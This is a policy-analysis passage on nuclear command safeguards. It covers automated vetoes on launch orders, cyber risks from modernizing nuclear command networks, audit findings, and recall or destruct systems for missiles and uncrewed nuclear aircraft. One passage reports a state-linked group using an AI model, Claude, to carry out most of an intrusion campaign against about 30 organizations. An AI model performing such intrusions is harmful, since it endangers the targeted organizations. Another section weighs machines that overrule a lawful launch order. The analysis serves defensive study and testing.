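An override brings back the risk of wrongful use if the people who hold it are the ones who were fooled. If they already believe an order is real and override 95 percent of all vetoes, wrongful use would return almost to its original rate. A separate team with its own copy of the order and its own link to headquarters might override 90 percent of mistaken vetoes but only 10 percent of correct ones.

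| Arrangement | Wrongful orders that lead to use | Valid orders that fail |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% |
| People with a veto | 1 in 200,000 | 3.0% |
| With an override for the same people | About 1 in 10,500 | 1.1% |
| With an override for a separate team | About 1 in 69,000 | 1.2% |
| Veto without an override, but people ten times less careful | 1 in 20,000 | 3.0% |

In this example, the separate override keeps most of the protection and removes most of the downside. It would work much less well if both teams relied on the same corrupted message.

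The last row covers crews who relax because they expect the machine to catch mistakes. With a veto that stops 95 percent of wrongful orders, the crew's error rate would have to rise more than twentyfold before the crew and machine together did worse than the crew alone. Many of the extra mistakes would probably involve easy forgeries, which the machine should be good at catching, so the break-even point may be higher.

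Still, a separate experiment by Skitka with individuals gives some reason to worry, because participants who felt that the automated aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors. Hiding the machine's result until both officers have recorded their decisions, as with the warning data discussed earlier, would stop them from copying it, but they would still know that a veto existed. Random exercises with the veto switched off would show whether they had become less careful, and knowing about these exercises might keep them alert.

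Budget officials could undo the benefit more thoroughly by treating a successful veto as a reason to remove one of the people, and the calculation for an added veto would then no longer apply. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) suggests barriers against such drift, which would keep a support tool from taking on a more sensitive role without new tests, another review and fresh authorization. One such barrier could be a circuit that physically allowed the machine to break the launch circuit but not complete it. A later software update could then change when the machine blocked a launch, but could not give it the power to fire.

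### Whose decision a veto changes

Only the president may order the use of American nuclear weapons, so a machine that blocked a valid order would take away some of the president's authority, even if it could never launch a weapon itself. The people who chose its training data and set its threshold would gain some influence over whether the country retaliated.

The objection is much weaker for machines that check only whether an order is genuine. A coded lock also stays locked without the right code, but it protects the president's authority against anyone who tries to act without that authority. A veto on forged orders has the same purpose. If it blocks a real order by mistake, that is a malfunction and adds to *f*.

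A machine that judged whether an attack was real or a response was wise could prevent a war started by mistake, but only by overruling someone with the legal right to decide. Supporters could reply that a president might adopt such a check in advance, knowing how little time he would have to think in a crisis. He could also have the machine delay a launch instead of refusing it, perhaps for ten minutes unless a second sensor confirmed the attack. A participant in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable argued that slowness can help calm a nuclear crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy.

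A president who adopts the check in peacetime may want to remove it in a crisis. If he can cancel it immediately, it is closer to Sankaran's adviser than to a veto. If he cannot, he is bound by a decision he made when he may have known less, and his successor may be bound by it without ever having agreed to it. Congress would probably also want a say in any device that could stop a lawful presidential order. A check on whether the order is genuine raises few of these problems, so it is easier to defend.

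### Trials that would test the designs

The Federation of American Scientists wants tests of AI for nuclear uses to cover reliability, false alarms, manipulation by an enemy and changes in a model's performance over time. It also wants people and the AI tested together in realistic conditions. For an automated veto, the most important result would be how often the people and the AI both fail on the same launch order.

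Measuring a joint failure rate of one in a million directly would take about three million staged orders, far too many for human crews. But testers can first use software to find forgeries that the machine accepts. If the machine wrongly accepts 1 forgery in 1,000, then testing it on 100,000 computer-generated forgeries should yield about 100. Testers could mix the accepted forgeries with genuine orders and show them to crews who had not seen the machine's answers.

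If the crews also wrongly accept 1 forgery in 1,000 and their errors are independent of the machine's, they have a 90 percent chance of rejecting all 100. If 5 percent of errors have a common cause, they should accept about five and have less than a 1 percent chance of rejecting them all. A fairly small trial could therefore distinguish the two cases, at least for the kinds of forgery it includes. A team of attackers who knew how the software worked would have to supply the cleverer forgeries.

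A further trial could compare two people, one person with a machine, and two people with a machine. Each group would handle the same mixture of genuine orders, forgeries and damaged messages. After several months, testers would switch the machine off without warning in some exercises. If people who had worked with it then accepted more forgeries than those who never had, that would be evidence that the machine had made them less careful. Comparing the group of two people with the group of one person and a machine would show whether replacing a person with a machine makes the checks worse overall.

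Testers should also try to trigger the veto on valid orders, with the override available and communications partly jammed. They should measure how many orders get through and how long each takes, because an order that arrives after the missiles have been destroyed has failed. They would have to repeat the trials after every significant software update, since a new model might share more of the crew's mistakes even if it made fewer of its own.

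## Whether digital networks open a path to unauthorized launch

A forged launch order has to travel over a network before a crew or an automated checker can judge it. Lin (2021) points out in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* that the technology controlling American nuclear weapons is older than the internet, which has made it hard to reach remotely. The United States is now replacing much of it with digital equipment that is easier to connect to other systems and therefore potentially easier to break into.

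### What old equipment keeps out

Analogue equipment has little or no software for an intruder to change, and a dedicated line between two command posts has no connection to the internet. To tamper with such a link, an intruder would usually have to get to the site, understand a decades-old design, and then repeat the work at each additional site. Hays writes that these older systems are less exposed to some modern kinds of cyberattack.

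Malicious software can still get into an isolated system when staff load data, install spare parts or make repairs. Wehsener and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, which compromised Iranian centrifuge equipment in 2010 even though the equipment had no connection to outside networks. They recommend that operators of nuclear command systems "assume breach" and work as if an intruder were already inside. Lin gives much the same advice.

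### What modernization adds

The replacements Hays lists include a ground system for data from new missile-warning satellites, terminals for future communications satellites, and aircraft to succeed the ageing E-4B command posts. The Pentagon wants all of these to work as one integrated architecture. Integration could make the command system faster and better able to survive damage, but it also means more software, more suppliers and more sharing with conventional forces.

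Lin, like Avin and Amadae, expects each function that designers add to increase a system's exposure to attack. It is also hard to justify spending time and money on security, because it adds nothing that users can see and a less secure system is always quicker and cheaper to build. This conflict is older than digital networks. In 1954 General Chidlaw, who commanded American continental air defence, warned that "if you want security, you must be prepared for inconvenience".

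Hays sees particular risk where old equipment connects to new. Suppose an old receiver accepts every message on its line as genuine because only one command post can send on it. If engineers connect the line to a digital gateway, the receiver will still accept every message as genuine, even though some may now come from elsewhere. An inspector who tested the receiver and the gateway separately might miss this flaw.

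Attackers could also reach nuclear systems through suppliers. Wehsener and colleagues consider many defence contractors insecure, and point to the SolarWinds hack of 2020, in which intruders reached other organizations through a software company's product. Lin thinks a capable state could attack the supply chain at any stage, from writing the requirements and making the chips to daily operation. His article *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* cites SolarWinds and several other breaches as signs that American nuclear forces may be far more vulnerable than policymakers realize. The inference is loose, because the other breaches hit a pipeline company, a meat processor and an aid agency rather than weapons.

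Sharing equipment with conventional forces creates a different problem. American early-warning satellites can detect both intercontinental missiles and the shorter-range missiles of a conventional war. *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, an interview with Lin about his book (Kuo, 2021), describes how China or North Korea might attack the satellites' computers to weaken American defences against short-range missiles. American leaders might then fear that they could no longer see a nuclear strike coming.

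### Four effects of an intrusion

Lin divides attacks on nuclear command into those that undermine "always" and those that undermine "never". Some of the most worrying effects fit neither category well, because they work by changing what leaders believe.

| Effect of an intrusion | Wrongful-use risk (*u*) | Failure-to-execute risk (*f*) | Wrongful but authorized launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| False order | Rises if the order passes authentication and the crew | Rises if crews start to doubt genuine orders | Not affected |
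| False warning | Not affected directly | Not affected directly | More likely |
| Blocked order | Rises if silence leads someone else to fire | Rises | More likely if leaders expect it and act early |
| Lost confidence | Rises if leaders loosen controls to compensate | Rises if crews question genuine orders | More likely |

A false order is the only one of the four that raises *u* directly. It could come from someone impersonating the president or a command post. Lin expects attackers to concentrate on deceiving the people in the chain of command, so strong encryption alone would not be enough.

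A false warning bypasses the codes and locks, because a president deceived by it still gives a valid order. An intruder could also hide a real attack. That changes neither probability as defined here, since nobody has yet given an order, but few weapons might survive to carry out a later one.

A blocked order raises *f*, as does one that an intruder alters in transit. If the state has a fail-deadly system or has given commanders advance authority to launch, the silence after a blocked order could also lead to a launch.

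Confidence can fall even if the intruder never does any damage. Spies and attackers break in by the same means, and Lin says the victim cannot tell which it is facing until the intruder's software acts. If 19 of every 20 intrusions discovered in peacetime are espionage, a government that always assumes it is under attack will be wrong 95 percent of the time. During a war the share of real attacks might rise to half, but that assumption would still be wrong half the time, with far more at stake. Lin imagines Russia or China entering American nuclear networks during a crisis to check that the United States is not preparing to use nuclear weapons. If the Americans discovered the intrusion, they might conclude that someone was trying to disable their forces and feel pressure to use them first.

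### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for nearly 45 minutes. Those missiles were one-ninth of the country's intercontinental missiles, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon*.

*No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reported the Air Force's early explanation that one launch control centre had transmitted in the wrong time slot. *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* reported that investigators also suspected a faulty circuit board, and the same type of part had failed at two other control centres in the late 1990s. Both explanations could be true, since a faulty board could make a centre mistime its messages. The Air Force found no sign of sabotage.

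Officials and a former missile officer disagreed about how serious the outage was. A Pentagon spokesman told the Associated Press (2010) that it was "not a significant disruption", and the Air Force said it could still have launched the missiles through an airborne control centre. If so, *f* rose only for orders sent through the ground centres. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that John Noonan, a former missile officer at the base, saw "a very serious reliability issue". In about 300 day-long alerts, he had known crews to lose contact with a single missile three or four times.

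Noonan's comparison shows why the outage was unusual. Even if each missile had a 1 in 100 chance of being out of contact at a given moment, the chance of losing contact with all 50 at once through unrelated faults would be effectively zero. The outage was a common-cause failure, and it happened in the old system, without an intruder or a modern digital network.

The outage also mattered for *u*. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) relayed reports that it had affected security protocols in the missile system. The control centres were receiving information they could not verify, so the Air Force sent security forces to check all 50 sites. Crews restored communications within 45 minutes, but the inspections took several hours. In a crisis, leaders could have only 15 to 30 minutes of warning in which to decide, too little time for such inspections to establish whether the missiles were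 secure.

### What auditors have found

The F.E. Warren outage was an accidental fault, but the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has examined deliberate intrusion. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed security tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons under development. Testers with fairly simple tools took control of systems and went largely undetected, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. According to Lin's summary of the findings, testers got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. They could also see operators' screens.

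Programme officials had believed their systems were secure, and they dismissed some test results as unrealistic. GAO thought the known flaws were probably only a fraction of the total, because the Pentagon had not tested every programme and the tests did not cover the full range of threats.

These results are limited evidence about nuclear weapons. GAO withheld the names of the systems and noted that developers might fix a flaw before a weapon entered service. Lin told Kuo that the systems included some nuclear ones, but outsiders cannot check this or find out which parts were vulnerable. The part matters because an intruder who controlled a weapon's maintenance computer would not necessarily be able to launch it.

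GAO's latest *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) names individual programmes, including a new radar for all 76 B-52H bombers, which have both nuclear and conventional missions. The Air Force plans to run two key cybersecurity tests on the radar only after production has started, although Pentagon guidance at the time of the review called for them during development. Late tests leave less time and money to fix any problems they reveal. The programme was already nearly 31 months behind its original production start date, and its officials say the old radar urgently needs replacing.

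This fits the earlier argument that schedule pressure delays safety work, though the link to unauthorized use is weak. A compromised radar could keep a bomber from navigating, which would raise *f*, but it would not give anyone the codes for the bombs.

### What AI had changed by 2026

Many of the flaws GAO described were simple, and AI can now exploit some weaknesses without a person directing every step. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, has found that newer models can complete longer and harder cyber tasks without human help than older models could.

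In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's AI model, Claude, to attack about 30 organizations. Claude carried out most of the operation, with people stepping in at only a few points. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login credentials that did not work.

The British tests and the attacks that Anthropic reported weaken the assumption that a long intrusion needs a large team of skilled people, since software can do much of the work. As far as is publicly known, neither involved a nuclear command system. They did not show whether an AI agent could cross a physical gap between networks, obtain sealed codes or persuade a missile crew to act.

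Defenders can also use AI, as in the cybersecurity work on nuclear command, control, and communications that Scharre and Depp mention in War on the Rocks. AI could watch for unusual network traffic and search the military's own code for flaws before an enemy finds them. This work has not been publicly tested on a nuclear system, so outsiders cannot judge how much it helps.

If AI speeds up the search for flaws equally for attackers and defenders, it might still favour the attackers, because defenders must also repair the flaws they find. Suppose defenders would find a certain flaw after 5 months and attackers after 15, and a repair takes 9 months to write, test and certify. The defenders would finish in month 14, one month before the attackers found the flaw. If AI makes both searches five times faster, the defenders will find the flaw after 1 month and the attackers after 3, but the repair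 will not be ready until month 10, so the system will be exposed for 7 months. Faster certification would solve the problem, but it might also let a faulty repair through.

### Remote launch and the indirect dangers

An outsider probably could not launch an American missile remotely. They would have to reach an isolated network, produce a message that matched the crew's sealed codes, and deceive at least two people. Most weapons would also have to be unlocked with a code. Even Avin and Amadae, who oppose any machine learning in NC3, conceded that it is hard to trace a path from a compromised peripheral system to an unauthorized launch.

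Much of Lin's concern is about indirect effects, though he does not rule out a false order. He told Kuo that senior American officials recognize the risk of a deliberate cyberattack on their forces. He thinks they are less aware that they might misread an intrusion and escalate by mistake, since few decision-makers like to admit their judgment could be wrong.

Both views could be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 1 serious attempt in 10 gets an intruder into a relevant network, that a forged order then passes authentication 1 time in 100,000, and that the crew accepts it 1 time in 10. The chance that an attempt produces an unauthorized launch is then 1 in 10 million.

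Suppose an intruder already in the network tries to create a false warning. The intruder can deceive one kind of sensor 1 time in 10 and the second kind 1 time in 100, and officers and the president act on the false warning 1 time in 100. The chance of a wrongful but authorized launch is then 1 in a million, ten times higher than for the forged order.

| Change | False order, per 10 million attempts | False warning, per 10 million attempts | Total |
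|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Authentication ten times better | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Second sensor ten times harder to deceive | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Intruder has a valid code 1 time in 1,000 | About 100 | 10 | About 110 |

With these numbers, better authentication would reduce the total by about 8 percent, while a more independent second sensor would reduce it by 82 percent. A military that measured its safety only by the strength of its codes would therefore spend too much on authentication and too little on independent sensors.

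As the last row shows, if an insider gives the intruder valid codes even once in 1,000 cases, the false order becomes the larger danger. The argument that remote launch is very unlikely therefore depends on keeping the theft of codes separate from the intrusion. AI could also make attempts more common. Ten times as many attempts would multiply every figure in the table by ten for a given period, even if no barrier became weaker.

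Steps that require a person may give less protection in a digital system than they did in an old one. An intruder who controls a shared screen can mislead both officers at once, much as the faulty aid misled Skitka's two-person crews. A separate telephone line, or an old radio left in place, would let the officers check what the screen shows.

Lin mainly proposes limiting what new systems do and giving people more time. He wants planners to identify the few functions nuclear command cannot do without and build an independent backup for them. He also wants conventional and nuclear systems kept apart where possible. He thinks giving up the option to launch on warning would weaken deterrence somewhat, but would let technicians check whether a warning came from a failure or an intruder before anyone acted on it. This would help most against false warnings and lost confidence, and hardly at all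 against a forged order.

### What independent tests could settle

A useful test would start with the testers already inside a full-scale copy of the network, with no live weapons attached. They would try to cause each of the four effects, and observers would record the following:

- How far a false order travels, and which barrier stops it.
- Whether a false warning survives comparison with a second kind of sensor and reaches the officers who brief the president.
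- How long a valid order takes to arrive when testers block some of the routes.
- How long technicians need, after they discover an intrusion, to establish which parts of the system they can still trust.

The case that remote launch is very unlikely would be much stronger if authentication stopped every false order, even when an insider helped the testers. If false warnings regularly reached the officers, Lin's concern about indirect effects would deserve more of the budget. The time needed to restore trust may be the most neglected of these measurements, and what happened at F.E. Warren suggests that restoring trust can take much longer than restoring the link.

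Testers can also estimate how many flaws they have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and a second team, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second team found half of the flaws that the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, and the total is about 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about 5. If they had only 3 flaws in common, the estimated total would be 100, with 68 still unknown. These estimates are usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. Giving one team the best available AI tools would show how many more flaws an attacker with the same tools might find.

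The old system should go through the same tests. Lin points out that it has not failed catastrophically and that engineers have corrected many of its faults, while a modernized system has no such record. He recommends running the two side by side until the new one has proved reliable. Engineers could use each disagreement between them to look for faults, which will sometimes be in the old system.

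Who runs the tests matters as much as their design. Lin told Kuo that only sustained testing by teams acting as the enemy can reveal the gap between security policy and what people actually do. The programme officials whom GAO interviewed had an interest in believing that their systems were secure, so the testers should report to someone outside the programme, and early enough for their findings to delay production. The military would have to keep the flaws secret, but it could publish how many tests it ran, which of the four effects the testers achieved, and how many flaws remained open after a year.

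## Recalling, aborting or redirecting a weapon after launch

An article in War on the Rocks points out that American safeguards concentrate on the time before the president authorizes nuclear use. Once a missile is in the air, the crew and the launch codes have no further effect on it, and stopping it requires a way to reach it in flight.

A way to stop a weapon after launch would affect both error probabilities, *u* and *f*. If a wrongful launch has probability *w* and commanders can stop the weapon with probability *a*, then *u* = *w*(1 − *a*). But if a fault or sabotage stops a weapon on a valid mission with probability *h*, *f* rises by almost *h*. With invented values of 1 in 10,000 for *w*, 0.9 for *a* and 0.01 for *h*, *u* falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and *f* rises by about one percentage point.

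### How long there is to change course

| System | Time to target | What commanders can change on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed bomber | Hours | Recall it, hold it or give it a new target, if the radio works |
| Land-based ballistic missile | About 30 minutes | Nothing, on missiles in service |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missile | 15 minutes or less | Nothing, on missiles in service |
| Ordinary nuclear cruise missile | Up to several hours | Nothing known, though its guidance computer could in principle accept a new course |
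| Uncrewed aircraft on patrol | Hours or days before any attack | Whatever its radio link and onboard rules allow |
| Burevestnik cruise missile (Russia) | 15 hours in the air in a claimed test | Not public |
| Poseidon torpedo (Russia) | About 10 to 57 hours in published estimates | Not public |

Under Strategic Air Command's recall rule, bombers flew to a point well short of Soviet territory and turned back unless they had received an attack order.

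Once a crew had the order to attack, only another message could stop it. If a recall message had reached 95 percent of aircraft, as the "go" word did in tests, about three of the 65 bombers on airborne alert in October 1962 would have missed it. The chance of reaching all 65 would have been about 4 percent, assuming that failures were independent and the message was sent once.

### Nuclear aircraft without crews

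Horowitz and colleagues distinguish a delivery vehicle, such as a missile, from the platform that launches it. A state expects to get a platform back, so it can send one on patrol. B-2 crews have flown missions of up to about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. A state that feared a first strike could therefore use uncrewed aircraft to keep more weapons in the air, or keep them there longer.

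But nobody on board would have physical control of the weapon. Horowitz and colleagues argue that leaders who sent such an aircraft on patrol would effectively delegate the decision to start a nuclear war to its communications link and onboard software. A bomber's crew can inspect a faulty switch, disconnect a computer or refuse a strange order. The crew can also misuse the weapon, so removing the crew eliminates one source of *u*, but the people who program and control the aircraft remain another.

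The US Air Force has preferred to keep crews aboard nuclear-armed aircraft. In a 2013 report on remotely piloted aircraft, it said that using them for nuclear strikes might not be technically feasible without new safeguards, and that it might not consider doing so even with them. The new B-21 bomber is reportedly "optionally manned", but in 2016 General Robin Rand called for it to have a crew aboard, especially on nuclear missions.

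In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues noted that the United States had not said whether it would ever fly the B-21 remotely with nuclear weapons, though they thought it very unlikely. A Russian air force general said in 2012 that his country could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. Neither statement is a binding rule, and both are too old to establish current policy.

### The link as a way in

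A radio link that lets commanders recall an aircraft also gives an enemy something to attack. The enemy can jam it so that no order gets through, spoof it by imitating a real signal, or seize it and issue commands. If the aircraft transmits, the enemy can also locate it from its signals.

Designers can reduce this last risk by having the aircraft receive signals without transmitting any. Commanders then do not know whether it has followed a recall order, and may have to tell a rival that a nuclear weapon is probably returning to base.

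They can also limit the commands the link accepts. If it accepts only "return", an enemy who seizes it can raise *f* by sending the aircraft home but cannot order an attack. If the link can also change targets or authorize a strike, seizing it could raise *u*. A return-only link follows the same principle as an automated check that can block a launch but not start one. The aircraft's other software would still need protection.

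Horowitz and colleagues note that software commonly sends an aircraft back to base when it loses contact, but they warn that this precaution cannot guarantee control. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran, which obtained its technology. Losing a drone that carried a nuclear weapon would be far more serious, even if the weapon's lock prevented unauthorized use.

Cutting an aircraft's communications link closes one route for intruders, but it also prevents the aircraft from receiving a recall order. Intruders could still get in through maintenance equipment. In the worst case Horowitz and colleagues consider, a third party takes over one country's nuclear-armed aircraft and uses it to attack another country, starting a war between them.

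### Frankel's destruct signal

Test missiles already carry a remote destruct system. A range safety officer can blow up a missile that goes off course, and Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, writes that one came within seconds of destroying a Trident II. Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to give missiles in service a secure version of this system. He called it a "destructive action link", by analogy with the permissive action link. For a land-based missile, it would work as follows:

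1. Sensors near the silo and infrared satellites report the launch to a control centre.
2. Someone with the authority to order launches decides whether this one was authorized.
3. The centre sends a secret code to the missile through satellites. Frankel calculated that a 12-watt transmitter in high orbit would be powerful enough.
4. A receiver on each re-entry vehicle, the casing that protects a warhead on its way down, recognizes the code and destroys the warhead in space.
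5. The launching country tells the target country where the missile is and when to watch for its destruction.

Simply disarming the warhead would be cheaper, but the target country would still see it coming and might retaliate. A conventional explosion might not convince that country either, because someone could fake one. Frankel therefore considered setting off the warhead at a very low nuclear yield, because satellites could detect the X-rays. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in space, so this option would also need a diplomatic agreement.

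Cruise missiles would be easier to stop. A coded message could make the guidance computer disarm the weapon, turn it towards empty ocean and raise it to an altitude where other countries could see it.

In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a weapon launched by accident or without authority. Frankel searched military and contractors' archives and questioned former senior officials, but found no official study of how to do this after launch.

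#### Could an enemy use it?

Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who says Strategic Air Command refused to put destruct devices on missiles in service because the Soviets might learn to set them off. General Power, who led the command, said that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would create a "fail-disable potential" for enemy agents. In this report's terms, he feared a large rise in *f*.

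Frankel answered that an enemy could not realistically guess the code. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so even if the receiver accepted 100 attempts, the chance of guessing it would be about 1 in 43 million. An eavesdropper would learn nothing useful either, because the code would be a random number with no message to decipher. Staff would encrypt each replacement code with another random number, used only once, before sending it to the control centre.

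Theft is a more serious danger, and Frankel did not claim to eliminate it. He suggested storing the codes for different missiles at different sites and splitting each code among several centres. Suppose a spy has a 1 percent chance of penetrating each centre, each centre is out of action 5 percent of the time, and all these events are independent.

| Centres needed to send the code | Chance that spies obtain it | Chance that it is unavailable when needed |
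|---|---|---|
| One centre | 1% | 5% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 9.8% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |

For wartime, Frankel added a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct receiver. Leaders could send it once they had irrevocably decided to attack, making a stolen destruct code useless. But a rogue officer could use the disable code to protect an unauthorized launch, so Frankel suggested keeping it high in the chain of command, even if leaders had passed launch codes to lower levels.

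Frankel's replies deal with espionage better than with reliability. Retired submarine commanders told him they were uneasy about added complexity, though they disliked destruct devices less than coded locks. He did not estimate how often a faulty receiver would destroy a missile on a valid mission, and without that figure nobody can tell whether the system would be worthwhile. He suspected that authorized and unauthorized launches had been about equally likely during the Cold War. If so, and if stopping a valid strike is as bad as failing to stop a wrongful one, the system is worthwhile whenever *a* is greater than *h*. For someone who thinks wrongful launches are much rarer, *h* would have to be much smaller to justify the system.

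#### Would it encourage hasty launches?

Frankel also thought that a president who launched on warning would have about 20 more minutes, while the missile was in flight, to find out whether the attack was real. He acknowledged the objection that leaders might then take more risks, but did not think this was realistic given nuclear history.

Under the earlier decision rule, the objection seems to deserve more weight. With *C* and *L* both 9, a government launches on any warning it thinks more than 50 percent likely to be real. If it could identify 80 percent of false alarms while its missiles were in flight, and destroy the missiles in 90 percent of those cases, it would stop 72 percent of mistaken strikes. If aborted launches did no harm, *C* would fall to about 2.5 and the threshold to 22 percent.

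If a government could abort its missiles in flight and therefore launched on weaker warnings, it would still stop most of its mistaken strikes. More of them would reach their targets than before only if it launched on over 3.6 times as many false alarms. But even an aborted launch could be disastrous if the other side saw the missiles coming and fired back before the abort.

### Poseidon and Burevestnik

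Russia is developing two nuclear-powered weapons that would take much longer than a ballistic missile to reach their targets. In May 2026 President Putin said that work on both was in its "final stage", according to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces — Putin*.

In October 2025, Putin announced a successful test of Poseidon, an autonomous nuclear torpedo. El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* (2026) reports a claimed range of up to 10,000 kilometres and a top speed that could reach 100 knots, though other accounts put the speed at 60 to 70 knots. The Khabarovsk, the first submarine built to carry Poseidon as standard, began sea trials in August 2026. The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026) says that nothing confirms the torpedo exists as a finished weapon, and disputes claims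 that it could cause a catastrophic radioactive tsunami.

Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military analyst, told the newspaper *Izvestia* that Poseidon could wait motionless in the ocean and set off when it received a signal. 凤凰网's *俄军“波塞冬”核动力无人潜航器试验推进 “哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇已出海测试* (2026) reports his remarks and says that experts expect the first Poseidons to be on duty before 2030.

It is not clear how the signal, or a recall order, would reach Poseidon. At 20 kilohertz, a frequency in the band navies use to contact submarines, a radio wave loses almost two-thirds of its amplitude in every 1.8 metres of seawater, so it could not reach a vehicle at the claimed operating depth of about 1,000 metres. Poseidon would have to rise, trail an antenna near the surface or listen for sound from an underwater transmitter.

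Recall matters for Russia's Poseidon torpedo because its journey is so long. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that at 70 knots it would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait and 57 from the edge of the Barents Sea. If it could not be recalled, two governments could agree to a ceasefire a day after launch and still be unable to prevent a nuclear explosion. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues did not know whether Russia could recall Poseidon, and had no evidence that it could choose its own target. One Russian source suggested that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces, but the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expected simple, reliable route planning.

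William Alberque, a former NATO official quoted in Newsit's *Το πυρηνικό υποβρύχιο Khabarovsk έβγαλε στη θάλασσα ο Πούτιν* (2026), imagines Russia launching a Poseidon torpedo early in a crisis and threatening to strike American submarine bases if the United States intervened. The threat would work only if Russia could hold the torpedo back or recall it, because otherwise the Americans would gain nothing by staying out. But if they knew Russia could recall it, they might doubt that Russia would carry out the attack.

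Russia claims that its Burevestnik cruise missile flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025, an average of about 930 kilometres an hour, which is plausible for a subsonic missile. CSIS's *Russia’s Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* reports that Norway confirmed the launch from the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, but this does not verify the distance. Putin said afterwards that Russia still needed to determine possible uses for the missile, according to Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*.

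In August 2026, both of Russia's aircraft for tracking missile tests were at Novaya Zemlya, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026). In late September, 72news.ru's *Washington Examiner указал США на отсутствие аналогов ракете «Буревестник»* reported that new tests of the Burevestnik were still being prepared and gave the missile's cruising height as 50 to 100 metres. At that height, a ground antenna at sea level could contact the missile only within about 40 kilometres, so a satellite or aircraft would have to relay a recall message from farther away. Russia has not said whether the missile can receive one.

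Aborting a flight of Burevestnik, Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, would be dangerous. Its reactor contaminates the air that flows through it, according to The Barents Observer's *No radiation measured in Norway after Putin's Burevestnik missile allegedly flew*, and a crash could spread more radioactive material. An explosion in 2019 killed seven people. American officials concluded that it happened while the Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile, RFE/RL reports. Diverting the missile to the open ocean would still be much better than letting its warhead explode over a city.

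### Six hours without contact

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft carrying a nuclear weapon is on an 80-hour mission, with its patrol area four hours from base, and loses contact for six hours. In one of every 1,000 such outages, the country's leaders have sent a valid attack order that the aircraft did not receive. The aircraft can return at once, loiter until contact resumes or its fuel runs low, or continue to its target as if the order had arrived.

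If the aircraft returns to base during a communications outage, it will be too far away to attack in time when contact resumes. If it loiters, it can usually carry out the order up to six hours late. But it has to leave the area at hour 76, so it will leave before contact resumes if the outage begins in the last 6 of its 72 hours on patrol, which happens about 8 percent of the time. Suppose another 2 percent of aircraft are lost while waiting.

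| Rule | Attacks without an order, per 1,000 outages | Valid orders not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Return at once | 0 | 100% |
| Loiter, then return | 0 | About 10% |
| Continue to the target | 999 | 0% |

The table leaves out hacking and failures during the attack. As with the backup launcher, the 999 attacks count towards *u* only if the leaders did not approve the rule in advance.

If a wrongful attack and a failed order are equally harmful, continuing is better than returning only when the probability that an order was sent is above 50 percent. Continuing is better than loitering only when that probability is above about 91 percent. Long endurance therefore weakens the case for attacking when contact is lost, because waiting preserves most of the ability to retaliate. A 40-hour mission would raise the share of outages in which the aircraft has to leave before contact returns from 8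 percent to 19 percent.

An enemy who knew the rule for aircraft that lose contact could exploit it. If the aircraft returned at once, the enemy could send a whole fleet home by jamming it briefly. If they loitered, the enemy would have to keep jamming until their fuel ran low. If they continued to their targets, jamming, a solar storm or a broken satellite could start a nuclear war.

Loitering is also risky, because an aircraft that has lost satellite navigation as well as its command link can drift off course by roughly a nautical mile an hour. It would need to wait well away from borders and carry enough fuel to get home. An onboard AI model could try to work out why contact was lost, but if it could also order an attack, the system would be fail-deadly, meaning that lost contact could lead to a strike.

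### What states would have to disclose

Much of the disagreement about uncrewed nuclear weapons depends on technical facts that a state could publish without revealing any codes:

- What the vehicle does when it loses contact, at each stage of its mission.
- Whether its link can only stop or recall it, or can also authorize an attack and change the target.
- Whether the warhead stays locked until a separate code arrives after launch.
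- How often the vehicle can receive a message, and how long it can wait for one.
- How often recall and abort systems have failed in tests, and how often they have stopped a vehicle that should have continued.

A state would have a good case that removing the crew need not greatly increase *u* if it showed that its vehicles return or loiter by default, accept only restraining commands over the link and keep their warheads locked. If a vehicle instead moved towards an attack when it received no commands, or if a single remote command could start an attack, the fear that automation erodes safeguards would be well founded.

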